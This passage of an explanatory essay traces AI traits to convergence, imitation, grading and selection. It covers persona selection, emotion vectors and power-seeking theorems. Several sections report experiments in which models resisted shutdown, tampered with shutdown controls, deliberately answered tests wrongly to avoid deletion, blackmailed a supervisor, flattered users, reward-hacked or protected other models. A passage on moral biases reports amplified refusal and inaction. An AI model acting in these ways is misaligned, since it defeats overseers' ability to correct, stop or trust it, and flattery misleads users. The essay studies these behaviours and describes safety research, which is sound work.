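Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the long exchange of rebuttals that followed. They do not think the need for particular settings is fatal, because the brain might use those settings. They take the unrealistic place cells more seriously. They also point out that in models of this kind without path integration, the grids fall into two groups whose orientations differ by 30 degrees, whereas the grids in a real module all have the same orientation.

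Other researchers have found grids more often. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report them in networks that navigate by vision, and even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks, given suitable training settings. In *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024), grids appeared under a learning rule that uses only local information and is closer to what neurons could do. These findings are compatible with the results from the 11,000 networks, because a pattern can appear in many kinds of network and still be rare across all the settings a researcher might have chosen.

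Dorrell and Whittington conclude that models produce several realistic grid-cell modules when they combine path integration, a precise code for position that can be read nonlinearly, and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. If they are right, grid cells are a case of convergence, but the convergence requires similar constraints as well as a similar task. An engineer who wants to predict a human-like mechanism therefore needs to know what limits shaped the human version. It also helps to know how many trained networks did not develop the mechanism, but researchers seldom report this number alongside a striking example.

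### The persona selection model

Unlike all these systems, language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, or personas, because predicting what people write requires some model of their beliefs, aims and moods. In their account, later training selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, which is the character that users talk to. They compare personas to the forelimbs of early vertebrates, because adapting a useful structure is easier than developing a second one from scratch.

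On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. This explains emergent misalignment, in which models that learned to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. Suppose a model initially gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious, and that a malicious programmer slips in a security hole half the time and a decent one 0.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one such example raises the probability of malice to (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005), or about 50%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would have written it, and the probability would stay at 1%. These numbers are invented, but in experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts does keep the model from becoming broadly malicious.

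Some of the best evidence that AI systems imitate people comes from traits that are useless to them, like the finger bones in a flipper. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has described making mistakes on a laptop it does not have. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic when playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seems to get worse when it does. Rewarding good answers or good play seems unlikely to produce any of these traits, but all of them are common in human writing.

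Studies of models' internal activity also suggest that some human-like traits come from pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in this activity that corresponds to how much a model behaves like the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. Later training therefore did not create it. In GPT-4o, an internal feature that controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

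Some evidence counts against this theory. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 denied and confirmed that 3 + 5 = 8 in the same answer, which few human characters would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a sensible character and failing, like an author who gets a fact wrong. This explanation is plausible in each case, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support while any other behaviour counts as a failed portrayal.

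Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, in which a finished model is still just predicting text. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin, with heads leading to a task the model likes and tails to helping poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, not answer it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of this test, the base model chose the two outcomes about equally often. The Assistant's preferences had somehow spread to text written as the user, so later training did more than select a character the base model could already play.

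### Emotion concepts in a Claude model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked whether the emotions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expresses are only a matter of wording. The Anthropic team had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, all about a character who felt that emotion. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The result was an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity that represents one emotion.

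The vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, their response changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same. The vectors also affect what the model chooses. The team had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices, and converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

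Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). For half of the activities, the researchers artificially added a vector while the model read about the activity, to test whether the vectors cause the preferences. Adding "blissful" raised scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard chess rating scale, an activity that had been an even match for another would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. The vectors that had correlated most strongly with preferences also changed them most (*r* = 0.85 across 35 vectors).

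The team also found that the vectors influence how often the model engages in reward hacking, blackmail and flattery. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that they do not imply any feeling. The mechanism also appears to differ from the human one. A person's fear persists in the body and brain for a while, but the researchers found no such lasting state in the model. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, whether it belongs to the Assistant, the user or a character in a story.

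Models most likely acquire these emotion concepts through imitation, because they need them to predict what an angry customer or a grieving son will write. Later training may also have shaped the concepts' present role, much as evolution turned a leg into a wing. For example, if a vector for desperation makes a model work harder on difficult tasks, reinforcement learning could strengthen that vector's influence.

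### Dissonance and moral biases

People who write an essay against their own opinion tend to shift their opinion towards what they wrote, especially if they felt free to refuse. Psychologists usually explain this by cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant sense of inconsistency that people reduce by changing their minds. *Kernels of selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies in which GPT-4o wrote a positive or a negative essay about Vladimir Putin and then gave its opinion of him. Its opinion shifted in the direction of the essay, and shifted much more if the researchers had given it the illusion of choosing which essay to write.

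The shift in opinion is weak evidence of anything like dissonance, because a model's opinion depends on the text in front of it, and a text that praises someone is likely to go on praising him. The effect of choice is more interesting, because carry-over from the essay would not obviously depend on whether the model chose to write it. But human text contains many examples of people standing by what they chose to say, and many accounts of dissonance experiments, so a good predictor of text might reproduce both effects without having any discomfort to reduce. One could test this by giving copies of a model the same essay and varying only whether the conversation presents it as freely chosen, as ordered or as somebody else's work. Lehr and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

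Other biases are stronger in models than in people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with good consequences, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, which is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better results.

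A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", a bias the human participants did not share. These models might therefore reject an action under one wording of the question and endorse it under another. The team found these biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, with 491 people for comparison.

The models' biases are stronger than people's, which suggests that copying people is not the only cause. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that fine-tuning was the likely origin. Developers who teach a model to turn down harmful requests may also be teaching it that "no" and inaction are safe. But fine-tuning changes many things at once, so the comparison cannot separate the influence of the example answers from that of the graders. Also, not every preference for inaction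 is a mistake, since many moral philosophers think there is a real difference between doing harm and allowing it.

### Graders who like to hear that they are right

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the truth, is the clearest example of a trait that human-like graders could produce. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 leading models and people responded to accounts of someone's actions. The models approved of the actions about 50% more often than the people did, including in cases that involved deception or manipulation.

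The same team then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one of them, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Developers often use ratings like these as a reward when training models.

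Even a slight preference among graders can have a large effect over repeated updates. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and graders score those answers 0.7 on average and honest corrections 0.6. Under the replicator equation, each round multiplies the odds of agreeing by 0.7 / 0.6. After ten rounds, the model would agree 54% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues did not train any models in their experiments, so their results show what people reward but not how that reward affects a model. An episode at OpenAI provides some evidence of the effect. In April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users so blatantly that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update included several other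 changes, so the effect of the new reward can't be isolated, but the result is what we would expect if graders were an important cause of sycophancy.

Flattery also shows that the sources can overlap. A courtier flatters a king because the king hands out favours, and a chatbot is in a similar position because its graders reward it for pleasing them. To this extent, sycophancy is a convergent solution to a social problem, but the model could also have learned it from the many accounts of courtiers in its training text.

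### Sixty runs from one model

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how much chance can matter when nothing else decides the outcome. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model from Alibaba, in 60 separate reinforcement learning runs. The 2,400 prompts were mostly about the model itself, its welfare, the risks of AI and moral dilemmas. The model answered each prompt 16 times and then chose its own reward for each answer, from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria. In half of the runs, Zhong told the model, when asking for the reward, that it could use the training to shape itself. In the other half, Zhong just asked for a grade.

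All the runs used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models had noticeably different personas. Some claimed human-like feelings, and others professed love for the universe or loyalty to the Party. One produced strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10", apparently to get a high mark. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, while the trained ones gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

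Early luck is a plausible explanation, as in Geodesic's simulations. Here its effects could also compound, because each update changed the grader along with the model.

Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and it has an important confounder. Many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, so a "yes" when asked if they were suffering meant little. Zhong therefore also looked at the results without those models. The model was tiny by current standards, and few developers would let a model grade itself without criteria. Chance would matter much less in a demanding task with an accurate grader, as the two similar runs of AlphaZero suggest.

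The tendencies a model acquires in pretraining also limit how much its later character varies by chance. In another small project, *what am i if not an ai*, 60% of the reward depended on how a model referred to itself as an AI, and the rest on how engaging and coherent it was. A Mistral model took on much the same human character in every run, a Catholic who was usually an American immigrant or an immigrant's child, although the name varied. A Llama model became a different person each time, but always an outdoorsy, working-class American.

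### What might survive heavy reinforcement learning

A single model can combine traits from several sources. *Ring-Zero* (Zhou, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-weight model without human-annotated data. The model began checking its own work and trying several lines of reasoning in parallel. It also began to write about itself in human terms and showed "context anxiety", developers' term for when a model seems worried about running out of room for its text.

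Training in which no person writes or grades the answers normally starts from a model already trained on human text, so the human-like traits that result may come from imitation rather than convergence. Checking one's work probably spread because the task rewards it. Talking like a person does not obviously help with mathematics, so imitation explains it better. Context anxiety, in which a model rushes to finish as it nears its context limit, could come from either. Hurrying can help the model finish in the space left, but it doesn't need to sound anxious to do so.

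By the same reasoning, convergence best explains other abilities and habits that a task rewards in almost any learner, such as planning and taking precautions. Imitation explains emotional language, a human self-image and most of what people would call personality. Grading explains flattery and probably much of the excessive caution. Chance explains which of several equally successful characters a model ends up with, but it should rarely explain a trait that appears in many companies' models.

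Traits learned by imitation are the most vulnerable when developers use much more reinforcement learning. Pretraining rewards a model for writing as people do, but a program that checks a proof or runs a test scores the result regardless of whether the reasoning was human-like. Reinforcement learning will therefore preserve traits that help with the task and weaken those that hinder it. Suppose half of a model's attempts include expressions of panic, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.55 while the rest earn 0.60. Under the replicator equation, the share with panic would fall to about 1% in 50 rounds. Traits that don't affect the reward avoid this pressure, but they can still change as a side effect of other updates, with nothing to restore them.

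There are already signs of this. Zhou reports that simply scaling up training often made the model's reasoning hard to read, so the team had to design its training methods to avoid this. AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can produce a system that pursues a goal with great skill without simulating any human character. Marks and colleagues accept that much longer training could give language models goals of this kind, especially if the models work with unfamiliar inputs, such as industrial sensor readings, for which no human character offers a guide.

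So far the personas have been fairly durable. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their theory predicted behaviour about as well at the end of 2025 as before, even though developers had greatly expanded the later stages of training that year. This is an informal judgement by people who favour the theory, but there are reasons it could be right. Adapting an existing character is often the easiest way to earn the reward, and developers still train their models for conversation, where sounding like a sensible person helps. New models are also trained on text written by earlier chatbots, so the Assistant is itself becoming a familiar character.

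Human-like traits may also persist in some situations and disappear in others. One commenter in the forum discussion *the persona selection model* predicts that more reinforcement learning will distort the existing persona instead of replacing it. *RL creates split personas* argues that a model could learn to behave ethically in ordinary conversation but pursue success regardless of the consequences in complex coding tasks. Developers who tested such a model by chatting with it would learn little about how it behaves when it writes code on its own.

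## Would a system that never evolved want to survive?

Natural selection favoured animals that avoided death, because they left more offspring. A neural network leaves no offspring, and several scientists have concluded that an AI system will not want to survive or dominate unless people build that desire into it.

### No evolution, no drives

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun defend this view in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). Their argument has three premises:

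1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Animals aim at survival, and some at dominance, because natural selection built these aims into their nervous systems.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.

Zador and LeCun conclude that AI systems will have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals we set for them. They think people miss this because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance, which makes the two seem linked. But Asian elephants are also intelligent, and the females live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. This suggests that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

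The psychologist Steven Pinker complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Shermer, 2017). Others worry that a superior intelligence could leave us as powerless as we have left gorillas. *The Selfish Machine* answers that natural selection produced both humans and gorillas, and asks why an AI that did not evolve would want to dominate anyone. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, also attributes such fears to our habit of projecting human drives onto machines, but allows that a system competing for resources could develop a tendency towards self-preservation.

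The three premises are plausible, and they defeat the simple argument that AI will try to survive because animals do. But the conclusion follows only if natural selection is the sole possible source of self-protection. There are at least two others, and neither requires anyone to build the trait in. A system that plans might protect itself after working out that it cannot reach its goal once it is off. A language model might also copy self-protection from the writings of people, who did evolve.

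### Survival as a means to other goals

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a system can have a reason to protect itself without any survival instinct. Bostrom's list of goals that would be useful for almost any purpose includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For survival, the argument goes like this:

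1. The system has a lasting goal and chooses actions by how much it expects them to help.
2. For most such goals, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running.
3. So it has a reason to avoid shutdown.
4. It will act on this reason unless it has a stronger reason not to.

The same argument applies to acquiring resources. A system whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will calculate more of them with more computers.

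The first premise fits some systems better than others. A chatbot answering a single question has hardly any lasting goal, but an agent that spends days on a software project behaves much more as if it had one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, focuses on the difference between having a reason to do something and doing it. A system may have several goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Suppose a system values finishing its task at 10 and obeying a shutdown order at 8. If it ignores the order, it has a 90% chance of finishing, which is worth 9. If it obeys, there is a 20% chance that someone else will finish the task, so obeying is worth 2 + 8 = 10, and it shuts down. If nobody else could do the work, obeying would be worth only 8, and the system would stay on. The system has a reason to stay on in both cases, because doing so makes the task more likely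 to be finished, but that reason outweighs the value of obeying only in the second.

Thorstad points to work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on systems that are unsure what people want. Such a system can take an order to stop as a sign that carrying on would do harm, which gives it a reason to comply. A system that is certain of its objective learns nothing from the order and has an incentive to disable its off switch, unless the person in charge is perfectly rational.

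### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model has a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They asked what optimal policies have in common across all the ways of assigning rewards to states.

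Suppose a machine stands at a fork. Going left shuts it down for good. Going right takes it to a corridor with three rooms, and it can stay in any one of them forever. Say the four possible endings are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points per day, in an order we don't know, and that only the long run matters. The points can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown is the best ending in 6 of them and one of the rooms is best in the other 18, so the machine should usually go right.

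The proof relies on swapping rewards. If shutdown is best in some assignment, swapping its reward with that of any one of the three rooms makes that room best instead. So each assignment in which shutdown is best has three counterparts in which staying on is best.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the reward an optimal machine could get from there, averaged over many possible ways of assigning rewards. If each ending's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown averages 1/2, while the best of the three rooms averages 3/4. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and need not involve controlling anyone.

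Their general result is that, in environments with the right symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. When only average long-run reward counts, optimal policies also tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown allows only one outcome and continuing to run allows others. In Pac-Man, for example, getting caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's actual score.

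This answers the charge that only a human prejudice could make anyone expect self-preservation from a machine. But it is a theorem about reward functions and the policies that are best for them, and it leaves out much of what matters for a trained system:

- "Most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Developers do not choose rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.
- The tendency depends on looking ahead. A machine that cared only about its next step would be as likely to prefer shutdown as the corridor.
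- Trained systems are rarely optimal, and usually see only part of their surroundings.
- Training may not produce a system that aims at its reward at all, as Turner himself later argued.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond optimal decision-making to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. The last of the four limits remains. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the prediction to learned policies only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

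Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close this gap in 2023. They considered a trained agent in a situation unlike any in its training, and assumed that it was equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits the training. By swapping rewards, they showed that under this assumption the agent will probably avoid shutdown if the new situation offers enough alternatives. Thorstad objects to the assumption, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. The objection seems right, because models carry what they learn over to new cases in patterned ways, not as if their goals were drawn at random from those that fit the training. But the pattern could still be a bad one. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks despite every obstacle might treat a shutdown order as another obstacle.

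### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues that even if an AI's desires are random, most of Bostrom's conclusions do not follow. He distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he does not try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind first, since that would delay the milk.

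Using decision theory, Gallow finds that a system with random desires would be biased towards three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its present desires, and those that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. In his sense, a system with four options is biased towards one if it picks that option more than 25% of the time, so the favoured choice may still be unlikely.

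Gallow and Turner's team disagree less than they seem to, since both accounts imply a bias towards keeping options open. In the fork example, the machine goes right in three quarters of cases because going right gives it a choice of rooms. If there were only one room on the right, the odds would be even. Gallow argues that this bias is not the same as seeking survival or power in the ordinary sense, though the two may lead to the same decision in a particular case. They will often do so when a system faces shutdown, which usually ends its choices, but the bias may be too weak to outweigh the disadvantages of resisting.

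Some people have replied to Gallow that resources would cost a superintelligence very little. He answers that a cost is something the system doesn't want, so this reply assumes we know what it wants. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the general doubt, and note that countries can seek power without trying to destroy every competitor. Other philosophers go further than Gallow. He grants that rationality requires a system to preserve its goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies this. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

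A better reply to Gallow, in my view of the dispute's structure, would drop the random desires altogether.

Developers build agents for particular jobs, many of them long, and an agent that shuts down halfway through a long job usually fails at it. This makes the second premise of the instrumental argument stronger for real agents than for random ones. But developers also train agents to follow instructions, which gives them a reason to accept shutdown. Only experiments can show whether agents with both reasons will resist shutdown or accept it.

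### Four explanations for resisting shutdown

A system that resists shutdown may be doing so for at least four different reasons, which call for different tests.

| Explanation | What drives the behaviour | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A wish to survive | The system values its own continued operation for its own sake | A smaller threat to the system |
| Survival as a means | The system has a goal that it can reach only by staying on | Finishing the work, or an assurance that someone else will |
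| Copying human stories | The system acts as people and fictional robots do under threat | A situation that does not resemble those stories |
| Persistence at a task | The system carries on with its instructions, with no thought for its own future | A clear instruction to stop |

### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and then answered more problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable of the thirteen models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

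Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if shutdown interfered with their task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%. Thorstad points out that most of the resistance that remained after a clear instruction came from one model, and that none of the models had to do anything seriously harmful to stay on.

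Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment, mainly on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, uses a stricter standard than Palisade's and counts even trying to hand in answers early as a failure to comply.

| Condition | Immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
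| Explicit priority for shutdown over the maths task | 100% |
| The same, with the model told it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model had handed in its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, 1,000 runs without a failure would occur only about 5% of the time. The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Palisade's own clarified prompts were less effective when the DeepMind team tried them, so the exact wording matters.

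Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its written reasoning was about finishing the maths task or saving its progress. A model with a strong wish to survive would also resist when it faced replacement and after it had finished its work, but the researchers saw no resistance in either case. They concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions and did not know which took priority. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, and Gemini often suspected that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle.

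One commenter on the article argued that a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown would help, and still give more weight to an explicit order. On this view, clear instructions hide the instrumental reasoning without removing it, and more training on long tasks will strengthen it. Another replied that the results require only a narrow version of the reasoning, in which shutdown would prevent this particular task, and are not evidence that training has built up a general tendency towards self-preservation. The narrow version fits the experiment well, but it is hard to distinguish from mere persistence because the maths task and the model's operation ended together.

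### Follow-up experiments in 2026

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing jobs. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or tampering with a machine's shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those.

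Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. When the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the job lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Describing the stakes as critical changed nothing, and adding existential language lowered the rate by half a percentage point. Models therefore responded to what would get the job done, which is consistent both with persistence at the task and with seeking survival as a means to an end. In 74 of the 83 cases the researchers could confirm from the records, the model had tried the approved procedure first.

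METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion in August after investigating the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which is closer to seeking reward than to trying to survive.

A larger experiment gives more reason to think that some models respond to threats to themselves. In *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated person handed an agent a decision about its own future, such as whether to accept shutdown, retraining or a replacement. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of cases, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's broad definition of self-preservation includes protesting before complying and handing the decision back to the person. The scenarios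 also deliberately combined several pressures, so the overall rate is not an estimate of how often self-preservation occurs in ordinary use.

The agents' stated reasons varied. Among the cases of self-preservation, 37% cited the agent's own fate, 30% the task and 19% other people. Stated reasons can be misleading, but these responded to different changes in the scenario:

| Change to the scenario | Runs citing the agent's own fate | Runs citing the task |
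|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% |
| Restriction instead of permanent deletion | 3% | 12% |
| Work less likely to fail without the agent | Little change | About 6% |

If survival is a means to an end, task-related resistance should drop when the work no longer depends on the agent, and it did. The same explanation fits the behaviour of a coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

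On a short knowledge test, the agents gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. This behaviour is harder to explain by a task or other people's needs. It could reflect a wish to survive, but it is also what a character in a story might do.

Language models are trained on many stories about AI with a will to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes these stories as more revealing about us than about language models, but the two are hard to separate when the models learned from the stories. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, a Claude 4 model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled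 the shutdown, as a character in a thriller might. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. Copying from fiction could still explain this difference, because characters in thrillers also believe that their situation is real.

Models sometimes also protect other models from shutdown, which a wish for their own survival would not explain. University of California researchers suggested that this behaviour follows patterns in human data, since people protect their loved ones and even strangers, according to Fortune (2026). They also considered a general aversion to harming other agents as an explanation.

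The evidence is strongest that models persist at tasks and try to survive so they can finish them. Some models also react to threats to themselves. They more likely copy this from their pretraining text, which is full of creatures that fear death, than learn it from rewards, since no known part of their training rewards survival for its own sake. Developers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes stories about threatened machines, then comparing how often each deliberately fails a test to avoid deletion.

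## Competition and breeding among AI systems

Selection continues after training ends. Developers choose which versions to release, customers choose which products to use, and these choices affect which systems people copy and build on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes gradient descent as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, but adds that the need to cooperate or compete with other adaptive agents could strengthen the pressures on these systems. The traits that help a system spread may differ from those that earned reward in training.

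| Who selects | What varies | What later systems inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Trained versions and training recipes | Weights, data and methods |
| Customers | Competing products | Features that companies keep or imitate because they sell |
| Businesses that run AI agents | The instructions and tools around a model | The instructions of agents that did well |
| AI systems that design other AI systems | Possible successors | Whatever code, data or weights the designer reuses |
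| Nobody, if systems copy themselves | The copies | Whatever the copying preserves |

Inheritance is less strict among AI systems than among animals, because a company can copy a feature from a rival. Microsoft did this with browsers when it rebuilt Edge on the technology behind Google's Chrome, spreading Chrome's design through a competitor's product.

### Hendrycks's argument

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety used this kind of selection to predict what future AI systems will be like. The argument of Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, has five premises:

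1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ.
2. Later agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants will spread faster than others.
4. Competition between companies and between states will weaken human control over which variants spread.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the exceptions that allow altruism in nature will not protect humans from AI.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

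The first three premises amount to Lewontin's conditions, and AI development already meets them. The fourth is more doubtful. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it should usually earn more. Suppose it starts as 1% of all agents and earns 5% more than the first, and that businesses copy agents in proportion to their earnings. It would make up half of the population after about 94 rounds of copying, which would take less than two years with weekly updates. But competition alone does not determine which agent wins, because the second agent would die out if fines reduced its earnings to 5% below those of the law-abiding agent.

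For the fifth premise, Hendrycks reviews the main ways altruism evolves. Animals help relatives, but an AI system is more closely related to other AI systems than to us. Animals also help those who can help them in return, which would protect humans only while we have something to offer. Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete other groups, but a group of only AI systems might eventually outcompete one that included people. These points are reasonable for systems far more capable than humans. Current systems depend on people for electricity, hardware and permission to operate, so they still have much to gain from being useful.

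### GPT-4o and its users

Some traits help an AI system spread, and one of Hendrycks's examples is making people reluctant to switch it off. This happened with GPT-4o in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend or companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It also announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, so GPT-5 took on some of what people had liked in GPT-4o.

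Users' attachment to GPT-4o helped keep it in ChatGPT for about six more months, without any planning by the model. Some users also wanted to keep it because they preferred its writing or had built their work around it. OpenAI made the final decision both to keep the model and to retire it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when the company reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic, the opposite of selfish. On this view, the main danger is that chatbots confirm people's unrealistic beliefs. GPT-4o partly supports this, since OpenAI once had to reduce its flattery. But OpenAI later withdrew the model and then restored it, which shows that a submissive system can also be hard to remove, and so flattery can be selfish in Hendrycks's sense of the word.

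### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders of many kinds of dog have favoured meekness and obedience, and killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. His premises need only the minimal meaning, which covers dog breeding, but his conclusion depends on blind selection, in which nobody foresees and chooses the results.

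Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. AI is domesticated under this test because people decide which systems to develop, copy and discard. The result of domestication depends on what the breeders want, so it is not necessarily safe. Some breeders have wanted vicious dogs, and an army might want lethal AI.

A market complicates this, because it can produce results that no single company or customer wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, since airlines that neglected safety lost customers, and that nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. They admit that AI has more uses than either technology and that engineers understand it less well. But customers will select for safety only if they see the harm and suffer some of it themselves. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, and everyone hears about it, whereas if an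 AI agent cheats a third party on its owner's behalf, the owner may profit and nobody else may notice.

### The farm foxes

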